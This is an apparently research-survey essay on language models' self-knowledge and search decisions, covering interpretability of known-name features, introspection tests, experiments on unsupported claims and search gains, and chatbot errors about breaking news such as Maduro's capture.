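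This result is compatible with Moran and Whiting's because a model's hidden states may contain some information about what it can recall that its stated confidence doesn't convey. Moran and Whiting found similar information in the text that models wrote while judging their own abilities. On three of the six question sets, a simple program that counted features of this text, such as hedges like "maybe", predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no judgment.

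### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified one such internal signal in detail. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

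Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, where the model has already combined the parts of a name.

To test whether these features affected the model's behavior, the researchers changed the features' strength while Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model normally declined, but it invented an answer when the researchers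 strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

The unknown-name feature also reduced the activity of the attention heads that extract facts from a name, so it interferes with recall directly. The researchers had found the features in the version of Gemma that Google trained only to predict text. Google later trained the chat version with data that includes examples of declining to answer, and this training seems to have used a signal the model already had.

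In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and the model's answer, and found a related mechanism. Features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name strongly suppresses the default, but it says that it doesn't know when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name that leaves the default in place.

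This mechanism can fail when a model knows a name but little else. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. A signal for familiar names doesn't show whether the model knows the particular fact in question. A misspelling could also make a model decline a question it could have answered, as Gemma's response to "Michael Joordan" suggests.

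Models' stated confidence shows the same confusion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared confidence with how famous the subject was and with whether the model had already got that fact right. The models tended to give a confidence of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with little variation within each group. Among obscure subjects, ratings were slightly higher when the model knew the fact, but this knowledge accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge equally, while that of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely.

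Familiarity may also explain why different models' confidence is so similar. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the same names become familiar to all of them. Moran and Whiting found that confidence rises and falls together across models, as it would if it depended mostly on familiarity. That would also explain why the models share a large signal and each has only a much smaller one of its own, but nobody has shown that familiarity is the cause.

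### Tests of introspection

Some researchers make the stronger claim that models can observe and report on their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence is insufficient. They set two conditions for introspection. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second, the model must represent its internal states as such. Merely using them isn't enough, because a model does that in every task, including those that involve no introspection, such as labelling a film review as positive.

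They apply the first condition to an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) about conflicts between memory and context. For example, a model might remember that the capital of France is Paris but be given a prompt in which it is Rome. The experimenters measured from the hidden states how strongly the model held each belief and sorted the results into three groups. They then gave the model examples and asked it to predict the group for a new case. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct group 46 percent of the time for the remembered belief and 54 percent of the time for the one in the prompt.

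Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier scored 50 and 55 percent without access to the conflict inside the model, so the model's similar score is not evidence that the model detected that conflict.

The dispute over a 2025 experiment by Lindsey concerns the second condition. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the hidden states of Claude models, and the models could sometimes tell that this had happened. Singh and colleagues object that the models may have detected only that something was unusual. They repeated the test on four open models and added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody altered its hidden states. The models often mistook the prompt's influence for an alteration, even when instructed to distinguish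 the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this control on the Claude models Lindsey tested, which might have passed it.

There is also evidence on the other side. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict its behavior in other cases more than a different model's explanation of that answer does, even when the other model is stronger. Binder and colleagues similarly found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than outside models with the same information. Singh and colleagues accept that this second finding meets the first condition, but argue that it doesn't meet the second, because the model might simply be running through what it would do.

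To decide whether to search, a model needs a signal that reflects its own memory (the first condition), but it doesn't need to represent that signal as a fact about itself (the second). A developer could write a rule that starts a search whenever the unknown-name feature is active. The rule would involve no introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense, but it would probably prevent many invented answers about unfamiliar people. It would not have prevented the wrong answer about Karpathy, because the model recognized his name.

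## Do models check when a check is available?

When a model misremembers a fact and doesn't search, the cause could be poor self-knowledge, since the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. An experimenter can rule this out by showing the model exactly which information is missing and giving it a way to get it. If the model still answers without checking, it has failed at deciding to check.

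### A gap the model can see

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests this with prompts that each contain a table of five candidates and a rule for working out whether exactly one of them qualifies. In one example, a candidate needs a YES in three fields. Lucas has all three. Emma has two, and her third field reads NOT_SUPPLIED. None of the other three can qualify.

According to the prompt, a missing value is unknown, not false, and there may be no single answer. The prompt gives the location of Emma's missing field and allows the model one query to look it up. The model must finish by naming a candidate as "established" or replying "not established". If Emma's field is NO, only Lucas qualifies. If it is YES, two candidates qualify and the correct reply is "not established", so the model has no basis for naming Lucas without the query.

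Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, named him anyway. In its reasoning, it wrote that a YES for Emma would mean two qualifying candidates, but that it couldn't confirm her value and so shouldn't count her. This treats an unknown value as a NO, which the prompt had ruled out.

Bronder's method detects such claims without using the right answer. A program fills the missing field with each possible value and works out the correct reply for each. If the replies differ, the missing value matters, and naming a candidate without it is an unsupported claim. Some unsupported claims are true, and Lucas may be the only one who qualifies, but the model is given the same table either way.

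Bronder ran Qwen twice on each of 256 prompts, with different random choices of tokens each time. Half the prompts used a second task, in which the missing value was a candidate's entry in the latest revision of a record. Qwen made the query in 469 of the 512 responses. It gave a final answer without the query in 39, and 33 of those answers were unsupported claims. The other four responses ran out of space. So Qwen usually checked, but when it answered without checking, its answer rarely acknowledged that the question was unresolved.

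The 33 unsupported claims came from 31 prompts, only two of which produced one both times. If every response had the same 6.4 percent chance of containing an unsupported claim, about one of the 256 prompts would produce one both times. The failures therefore look mostly random, and Qwen would probably have checked if given the same table again.

Google's Gemma 4 31B made the query in all 512 responses. This may show proper caution, or Gemma may make a query whenever it can. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every prompt had a missing value that mattered. Gemma also had its own prompt format and ran with sampling settings recommended for Qwen, so the difference between the two models' results may not come from the models alone.

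### What makes the model withdraw a claim

Bronder then tested what would have happened if Qwen had received the missing information. For each of the 33 claims, the program restored the conversation up to that point and added a reply from the query tool. It did this three times, with replies that differed by a single character, a code letter that the prompt had explained. The table shows what each reply would mean in the example:

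| Reply from the tool | Meaning in the example | What Qwen did |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | Emma's field is YES, so two candidates qualify | Withdrew the claim in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for the claim | Emma's field is NO, so only Lucas qualifies | Kept it in 33 of 33 |
| No value | Emma's field is still unknown | Kept it in 33 of 33 |

Qwen could evidently use the evidence, so its mistake was failing to get it. In the third row, Qwen had used its only query and the field was still unknown, so the correct reply was "not established", but it repeated its claim every time. Another turn to reconsider made no difference without new information. Bronder notes that earlier research also found models poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback. The experiment didn't include an explicit challenge, such as asking the model whether it was sure, which might have had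 more effect.

In an earlier version of the experiment, one letter always meant that the claim was wrong, so Qwen might have been reacting to the letter itself. Bronder therefore changed the meanings of A, B and C from prompt to prompt, and Qwen still withdrew its claim whichever letter meant that it was wrong. Qwen may only have looked up the letter in the prompt, but the task requires nothing more. All the corrections went from a definite claim to "not established". Bronder did not test whether Qwen would give up a premature "not established" for a positive answer.

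### A program that does the checking

Because the detection method doesn't need the right answer, a program can use it while the model is working. Bronder tried this in a separate experiment with 64 prompts that each lacked a necessary value. If Qwen's final answer was an unsupported claim, the program requested the missing value and sent it to Qwen for another try.

Qwen obtained the evidence itself on 41 prompts, replied "not established" on two and made unsupported claims on 21. Ten of these claims were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After the program ran 21 extra queries, Qwen corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and answers with adequate evidence rose from 43 to 64. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed more than half of the unsupported claims.

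Bronder also included 32 prompts with nothing missing, and deliberately gave Qwen redundant evidence on 30 of them. All its answers stayed correct. This suggests that unneeded checks do little harm to the answers, but doesn't show how often the program would make them in ordinary use.

The same model made unsupported claims on a third of the prompts here but in only 6 percent of responses in the main experiment, so neither figure is a good guide to how often it fails in general. Both tasks are also small and artificial. The checking program is possible because the missing field is marked in the table and the program has every value that could fill it. A question about Harry Shearer's nationality has no field marked as missing. A program could treat every fact absent from the prompt as missing, but it would then check every answer the model gave from memory, which is the same as the policy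 of always checking.

### Old facts and changed facts

For ordinary questions, the model has to work out for itself that it needs to check. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested this with GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the smaller commercial models of the time, using their makers' own search tools. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompts neither mentioned nor encouraged searching.

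One set of 783 questions covered facts from before May 2024, the earlier of the two models' knowledge cutoffs. An example is who was president of the Constituent Assembly of India between June 1947 and December 1948. Each model answered these questions once without search and once with search available.

The other 288 questions asked about the present, such as who the finance minister of South Sudan is. Kale kept only questions whose answers had changed after February 2025, the later cutoff, and asked the models these questions only when search was available. For both sets, Kale confirmed that the right answer appeared in the first one or two results of a Google search.

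| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old facts, search off | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy on old facts, search available | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on changed facts, search available | 68.4% | 60.8% |
| Searches per question, old facts | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Searches per question, changed facts | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Changed facts for which the model searched | 87.5% | 91.0% |

Access to the search tool raised both models' accuracy on old facts by more than 30 percentage points. Both models could in principle have learned these facts in training, but many are obscure, and the models searched about once per question on average. Claude searched no more overall for current facts than for old ones, averaging 0.94 searches per question on both sets.

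GPT-5-mini didn't search on 36 of the questions about changed facts (12.5 percent), and Claude didn't on 26 (9 percent). They answered all of these incorrectly. Neither the wording of the question nor any doubt about the answer had led them to search, although some questions contained words such as "currently". The score of zero is largely a result of the test's design, because Kale chose questions whose old answers were no longer correct, so the share of questions without a search is more informative.

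These failures can occur even when recall is accurate. A model could correctly remember who was finance minister when its training data ended, and be rightly confident in that memory, yet give an outdated answer. To avoid this, it would need to recognize that the minister may have changed since then, which is a judgment about the kind of fact rather than about its own memory.

Most of the errors on changed facts, however, came after a search. GPT-5-mini gave about 91 wrong answers, 40 percent of them on the 36 questions where it didn't search. Claude gave about 113, 23 percent of them without searching. When the models did search, GPT-5-mini was right only 78 percent of the time and Claude 67 percent, even though an ordinary Google search would have turned up the answer.

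Kale attributes many of these errors to badly worded search queries, partly because accuracy was lower on questions where a model searched twice. But a model is more likely to search again when the question is hard, which could also explain the lower accuracy. The study also didn't examine the pages the models retrieved. Some errors may have occurred because the pages lacked the answer, and others because the model found the answer and disregarded it. The grading required an exact match with one of several accepted wordings, so it may have counted a few right answers as wrong.

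### Confidence after a search

For the old facts, Kale also asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The models' calibration became worse when search was available:

| Model | Search | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | Available | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Available | 0.26 | 0.33 |

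Kale's figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that access to search makes models overconfident, whether or not the search has settled the question. Such overconfidence would matter to users, since an answer that follows a search looks well founded. GPT-5-mini was right 84.6 percent of the time with search available, so if it had claimed complete confidence in every answer, its ECE and Brier score would both have been only about 0.15. Its ECE was 0.27, which overconfidence alone cannot produce. Either the model was underconfident about many right answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures. Claude's ECE is also slightly above the highest value that overconfidence could produce at its accuracy, about 0.25.

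The prompts also differed. With search off, Kale asked for the model's confidence in the factual knowledge behind its answer and told it not to fabricate, but with search available, Kale asked only for its confidence in the answer. It is plausible that models trust an answer too much after searching, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

The confidence that the models stated with search off was more useful. Kale simulated a rule that allowed a search only when this confidence fell below a cutoff, and the rule gave higher accuracy than allowing the same number of searches at random. Low confidence was therefore some guide to when to check, though a rule based on advance knowledge of which searches would succeed did much better.

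### Tests on other models

Newer models have since replaced both of those Kale tested, and newer experiments don't repeat the test exactly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) comes closest. It compares five commercial models with and without their makers' search tools, though one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is older than the Claude model Kale tested. Its prompt also tells the models to search only for current information or "obscure facts you do not know". A model that answers from memory may just be following that instruction, so the search rates aren't comparable with Kale's.

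A model that skips a search can still answer correctly. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 103 open questions closed-book about facts that had changed after its training data ended. It got 24 right, so some changes must be possible to infer or guess, but it needed a source for the other 79.

Amani and colleagues' four models differed widely in how often they searched. Their logs of real conversations also showed large differences between topics, with travel questions leading to searches more often than health questions. Neither result shows how often a model failed to search when it should have, because the prompts, unlike Kale's, were not chosen to need a search.

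### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On Saturday, January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why this had happened, according to its article as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. WIRED also asked Perplexity, a search product advertised as giving real-time answers.

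ChatGPT said that Maduro's capture "didn't happen" and suggested that the user had confused real events with dramatic descriptions of them online. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus, who had heard about the test from an editor at WIRED, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. In the magazine's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, one chatbot said it would search for recent developments, then listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events.

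WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior". The training data for its version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so the model could not have learned about the raid in training. On this view, users should remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so if the cutoff were the obstacle, this answer would presumably have been out of date too. The researchers instead blame ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. They call this a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user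 asks.

The second test is limited evidence of inconsistency because there was much more news coverage of the raid by Monday, and OpenAI could have adjusted its software after WIRED's article without retraining the model. Asking the same question many times within an hour would have been a better test. But Bronder's experiment shows that such inconsistency can arise without any change in the news or the software, since when Qwen failed to check on one attempt, it usually checked on the other.

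The answers from that same Saturday morning are stronger evidence against blaming the training cutoff. The raid had only just happened, so no chatbot could have learned about it in training. Yet some found the news and others denied the raid had happened, so the difference must come from how the products handled the gap in their knowledge.

WIRED may still be right that such errors are to be expected, in the sense that anyone who knows how these products work could have predicted them. This claim is compatible with the Tow Center's view that the errors are unacceptable in a product sold as up to date.

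The cutoff also doesn't justify the denial. Training data that ends in September 2024 contains no evidence about whether anything happened in January 2026. ChatGPT had some reason for doubt, since an American invasion of Venezuela would have seemed unlikely in advance and users often ask questions with false premises. But this justified searching for news of an invasion or saying that it had no record of one. ChatGPT instead replied that the invasion didn't happen, treating missing information as a negative answer, much as Qwen did with Emma.

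The model may not have been responsible for Perplexity's answer. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. CJR explains that companies use automated routing systems to decide when a question needs a live search, because searching takes time and computing power, and that they don't disclose how these systems work. In Bronder's and Kale's experiments, the model itself chose whether to call the tool, but in a consumer product, other software may make that choice before the model writes anything. A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model or the other software failed.

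### The same question every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test consistency more systematically by putting the same questions to leading models every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the project's five criteria, two of which bear directly on checking. Timeliness covers whether a response reflects current information and whether the model recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date. Consistency covers whether the model gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The other criteria are factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, and balance on civic questions.

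The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is based on ten weeks of daily questioning. Fact-checkers assessed repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some models presented outdated information as current or did not account for a change in a policy or figure. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

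Several models also described rules that apply in only one of the UK's four nations as if they applied throughout the UK. This error is different from giving outdated information, and a search might not prevent it, because a model could find a current, correct page about the rules in England and still apply them to Scotland.

Asking a question every day tests consistency better than repeating it once, as the Tow Center did, because it can distinguish an occasional lapse from a lasting change. But it doesn't show why an answer changed. If a product answers incorrectly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, it may have searched only on Monday or found different pages, or the company may have updated the model overnight. To tell which happened, researchers would need a record of each search as well as the answer.

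An earlier trial by the charity gives a reason to keep such records. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, once before publishing articles about them and again afterwards. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. Corrections were available by the second round, but the answers alone don't show whether the models didn't search for them, didn't find them, or found them but disregarded them.

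## Do models search where searching helps most?

A question about that morning's raid on Venezuela obviously called for a search. Most questions are less clear-cut, and whether a model searches well depends on how much a search would improve each answer. To measure that gain, researchers have to compare the same model's answers with and without a search.

### The average gain depends on the questions

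Two tests in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) measure recall and search separately. The Parametric test has 2,104 closed-book trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The Search test has 1,884 questions that often take several searches. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom it describes but doesn't name. Every model uses the same search engine. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give scores for 15 models, including these five:

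| Model | Parametric (% right) | Search (% right) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 4.0 |

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 78.9 percent on Parametric and 85.6 percent on Search.

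Subtracting the Parametric column from the Search column does not give the gain from search, because the two tests use different questions. For the Parametric test, Google kept only questions that none of five open models could answer. For the Search test, it removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. That model then scored 60.0 percent with search. Nearly all of that score must be gain from search, but only because Google had already removed the questions the model could answer without it. Before that filter was applied, Gemini models of the time scored 30 percent without search and 38 percent with it on one group of two-step questions.

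The table does show that a model with poor recall can do well with a search engine. GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it scored higher on the Search test. (It also declined two-thirds of the Parametric questions, so its score there probably understates what it could recall.)

Other studies have tested models on the same questions with and without search, and the average gains vary widely. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, where models checked claims about facts that may have changed since training, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points, excluding abstentions. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines, five leading models gained only 1.5 to 5.2 points from unlimited searching. Search helps more with recent changes than with expert questions, which may require reasoning that no web page supplies, so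 the average gain depends on the questions as much as on the model.

### Running each question three ways

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines individual questions rather than averages. The researchers run each question without the tool, then with the tool required, and then with the model free to decide. The first two runs show what difference the tool makes, so the researchers can judge the model's decision in the third.

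Wu and colleagues divide that decision into need, utility and affordability. A model needs the tool if its answer without it falls below an acceptable standard. The tool's utility is the score with it minus the score without it, which is the search gain on a single question. Affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost. If the budget allows only *K* searches, the best plan is to use them on the *K* questions with the largest gains. This resembles a value-of-information calculation, except that Wu and colleagues measured the gains afterwards.

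The need for a search limits its utility, but a needed search may still not help. An answer that scores 0.9 without a search can improve by at most 0.1. An answer that scores 0 has the most room to improve, but it will stay at 0 if the search finds nothing useful.

For their main test, the researchers took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations, and asked seven models to write a paragraph about each. Nearly half the names had no Wikipedia page. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the paragraph's score was the share of claims it judged correct. A refusal scored zero. The table gives average scores for five of the models, with the share of prompts on which each one searched:

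| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Searching every time raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.01, as the first two columns show, because search improved some answers and made others worse. The last column shows that searching only on the 39 percent of prompts where it improved the answer would have raised the score by 0.09. Searching on the rest must therefore have lowered it by about 0.08.

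When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it searched on 32 percent of the prompts. That was close to the ideal number, but it scored no higher than if it had never searched, so it was searching largely on the wrong prompts. Wu and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes answered incorrectly, both when it needed help and when it didn't, and it sometimes searched after replying that it needed no help.

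Mistral never searched, and scored 0.70. Searching every time would have raised its score to 0.83, most of the available improvement, without requiring it to pick out the right prompts. Llama 3.2 searched on every prompt, so neither model's decisions depended on which name it was writing about.

None of the seven models scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. The scoring contributes to this, because a model gets the same zero for reporting that it doesn't recognize an obscure person as for making everything up. A search that turns a refusal into a partly correct paragraph therefore counts as a clear gain.

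### Why no model can reach the hindsight score

The policy in the last column chooses between two finished answers after both have been scored. Wu and colleagues call it an upper bound and "not a deployable policy". A model has to decide whether to search before it has the results, and before anyone can measure how well it will use them.

Picking the better answer in hindsight also raises the score partly through luck. Suppose that searching made no difference, and that each answer, with or without a search, independently had an 85 percent chance of being entirely right and was otherwise entirely wrong. Always searching and never searching would both score 0.85, but picking the better answer each time would score 0.98. Luck should matter less than in this example, because the real scores are averages over several claims and GPT-5.5's two answers draw partly on the same memory. It could still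 account for some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94, especially as GPT-5.5 chose its words partly at random.

The same caution applies to a more detailed breakdown for GPT-OSS-120B. Wu and colleagues sorted its answers by score into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 or more). Without search, 350 of the 500 answers were low or middle, which the researchers counted as needing help. Searching moved 154 of these (44 percent) into a higher group, but the other 196 didn't move up. Of the 150 answers that were already high, 48 dropped. Some of those would probably have dropped if the model had answered again without searching, because an answer in the top group can only stay there or fall.

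### Predicting need from hidden states

Wu and colleagues then tried to improve the decisions of the six open models without retraining them. They trained small classifiers on each model's hidden states from before any search. One classifier predicted whether the model needed help, and others predicted whether a search would improve the answer.

The need classifier predicted whether a model needed help more accurately than most of the models did themselves. When searches were limited to 40 percent of the prompts, letting the classifier rather than the model choose those prompts raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.75, Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71 and one Qwen model's from 0.74 to 0.78. It made no difference to GPT-OSS-120B's score. The comparison favors the classifier somewhat, because it ranked all the prompts before any searches were made, while the models used up their searches on the first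 prompts where they chose to search.

Without a budget, the classifier mostly saved searches. With it, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 72 percent of the prompts and scored 0.76, the same as always searching. Mistral scored 0.79 with it, well above its own 0.70 but below the 0.83 from always searching.

The classifiers for utility gave only small and inconsistent improvements. Wu and colleagues explain that need depends on the model and the question, so the hidden states can contain evidence of it. Utility also depends on what the search engine will return and how the model will use the results, and the hidden states contain no direct evidence about either before the search.

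### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search can also make an answer worse, particularly when there is nothing to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state). The other half are matching questions that do have answers, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

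Nine models answered the questions without search and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. The paper reports these changes relative to the starting values, as a 24.0 percent gain and a 12.8 percent loss. In percentage points, they are 13.3 and 7.0.

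The reported averages also overstate the loss. The nine models' individual rates of correct abstention without search average 53.6 percent, not the reported 54.7, so the drop is nearer six points than seven. Most of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight fell only from 52.7 to 50.2 percent on average. But when six of those eight searched the live web instead of Wikipedia, they averaged 46.5 percent, about six points below their result without search. Search therefore harmed more than one weak model, and the harm may be greater in the setting closest to real products.

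Xie and colleagues suggest that this happens because people mostly write down what they know, and few pages point out that a question has no answer. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models correctly abstained about 90 percent of the time or more when all the documents for a question contained such signs, but less than 20 percent of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions themselves, since a plainly absurd question is easier to decline and may also turn up more pages saying that it is absurd.

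More searching didn't fix the problem. The researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then leveled off. Correct abstentions declined as the limit rose, and the cost of each correct response kept growing.

Changing the instructions helped more. Telling six models that they could abstain raised their correct abstentions from 50.2 to 60.2 percent and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. Showing them examples of good abstentions raised correct abstentions to 63.4 percent and lowered accuracy slightly more. So part of the problem is that models tend to answer unless told that they don't have to. Xie and colleagues think a fuller solution may require further training.

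None of the nine models is among the leading ones now, and the questions came from existing tests rather than from users. The results are evidence that searching can make models worse at declining to answer when they should, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in current products.

### How much the gain varies between questions

To separate the effect of searching from luck, researchers need to run each question more than once with search and more than once without. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) did this in *SearchHorizonBench*, mainly with a DeepSeek model. They saved each conversation at a point where the model could either answer or search, then had it answer with what it had in one set of runs and let it make up to three searches first in the other. Asked for Leonard Nathan's birthplace, for example, the model was right in one of four runs without search and in all four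 with search.

The main set contained 1,632 questions, most of which require combining facts from two or more Wikipedia pages. The average search gain was 5.7 points. In a smaller set of 400 questions, allowing searches raised accuracy from 69.4 to 73.6 percent and increased the text the model processed and wrote from about 1,100 tokens to 6,800.

With so few runs, much of the apparent variation in gain is luck. If a model had an even chance of being right whether or not it searched, four runs each way would still produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Ning and colleagues remove this effect by using the fact that luck in one run is independent of luck in another. They estimate the average squared gain by multiplying the results of different runs, never a run by itself, and then subtract the square of the average gain:

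Variance of the gain = 0.0490 − 0.0568² ≈ 0.0458

The square root is 0.214, so the standard deviation is 21.4 points, nearly four times the average gain. Search must therefore make a large difference on some questions and little on many others. A model that could predict which questions are which would avoid many searches.

None of the methods that Ning and colleagues tested could predict which questions would gain most from a search. They had a model state its chance of success with and without a search, but the difference between the two numbers predicted the gain much worse than assuming the average gain for every question. They then corrected these forecasts using results from earlier questions, and tried other predictors based on the question's wording, its type and the number of steps it required. The best of these explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in gain. When they increased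 the training data to 1,100 questions from the same model and search engine, the best predictor explained 0.7 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Why predicting difficulty doesn't predict the gain

These predictors were much better at telling which questions the model would get right. Three invented questions show why that isn't enough:

| Question | Chance of being right without a search | Chance with a search | Search gain |
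|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| B | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| C | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

A model with perfect self-knowledge would know that it can probably recall the answer to A but probably not the answers to B or C, so it could safely skip the search on A. B and C are equally hard to answer from memory, but they differ in whether a page has the answer, whether the search engine finds it and whether the model reads it correctly. If the model searches whenever it is unsure, it will search for both.

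Ning and colleagues express this difference mathematically. For each question, they take the average of the two chances of success, called the level, and the difference between them, which is the gain. The average Brier score of a forecast of both chances then has three parts:

Brier score = (error in the level)² + ¼ × (error in the gain)² + luck

Correcting the model's forecasts with past results gave a Brier score of 0.180, compared with 0.215 for forecasting the same average chances on every question. This is little evidence of progress toward better decisions about searching, because 99.9 percent of the improvement came from the level. Knowing only which of five types a question belonged to would also have given most of the improvement, because some types were much easier than others.

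Even a perfect forecast of the gain would have lowered the Brier score by only about 0.011, so the 99.9 percent figure exaggerates the contrast. The predictors explained less than 2 percent of the variance in the gain itself, which is more direct evidence.

A model could better predict whether searching will help by first trying to answer both with and without it, but this takes more computation than it saves. Ning and colleagues tested a rule that takes less computation, in which the model answers twice without searching and searches only if the two answers differ. The answers agreed 65 percent of the time. Compared with always searching, the rule saved about 3,450 tokens per question on searches but used 2,210 on the trial answers, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. If saving 1,000 tokens is worth half a point of accuracy, the rule did worse than always searching.

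These questions are fairly similar, since nearly all ask for stable facts from Wikipedia. A predictor would probably explain much more of the variation in a broader set that included both the day's news and schoolbook facts.

### What it means to search "when needed"

No tested system comes close to searching on exactly those questions where a search would improve the answer. No model could fully meet this standard, because whether a search helps depends partly on pages the model hasn't read.

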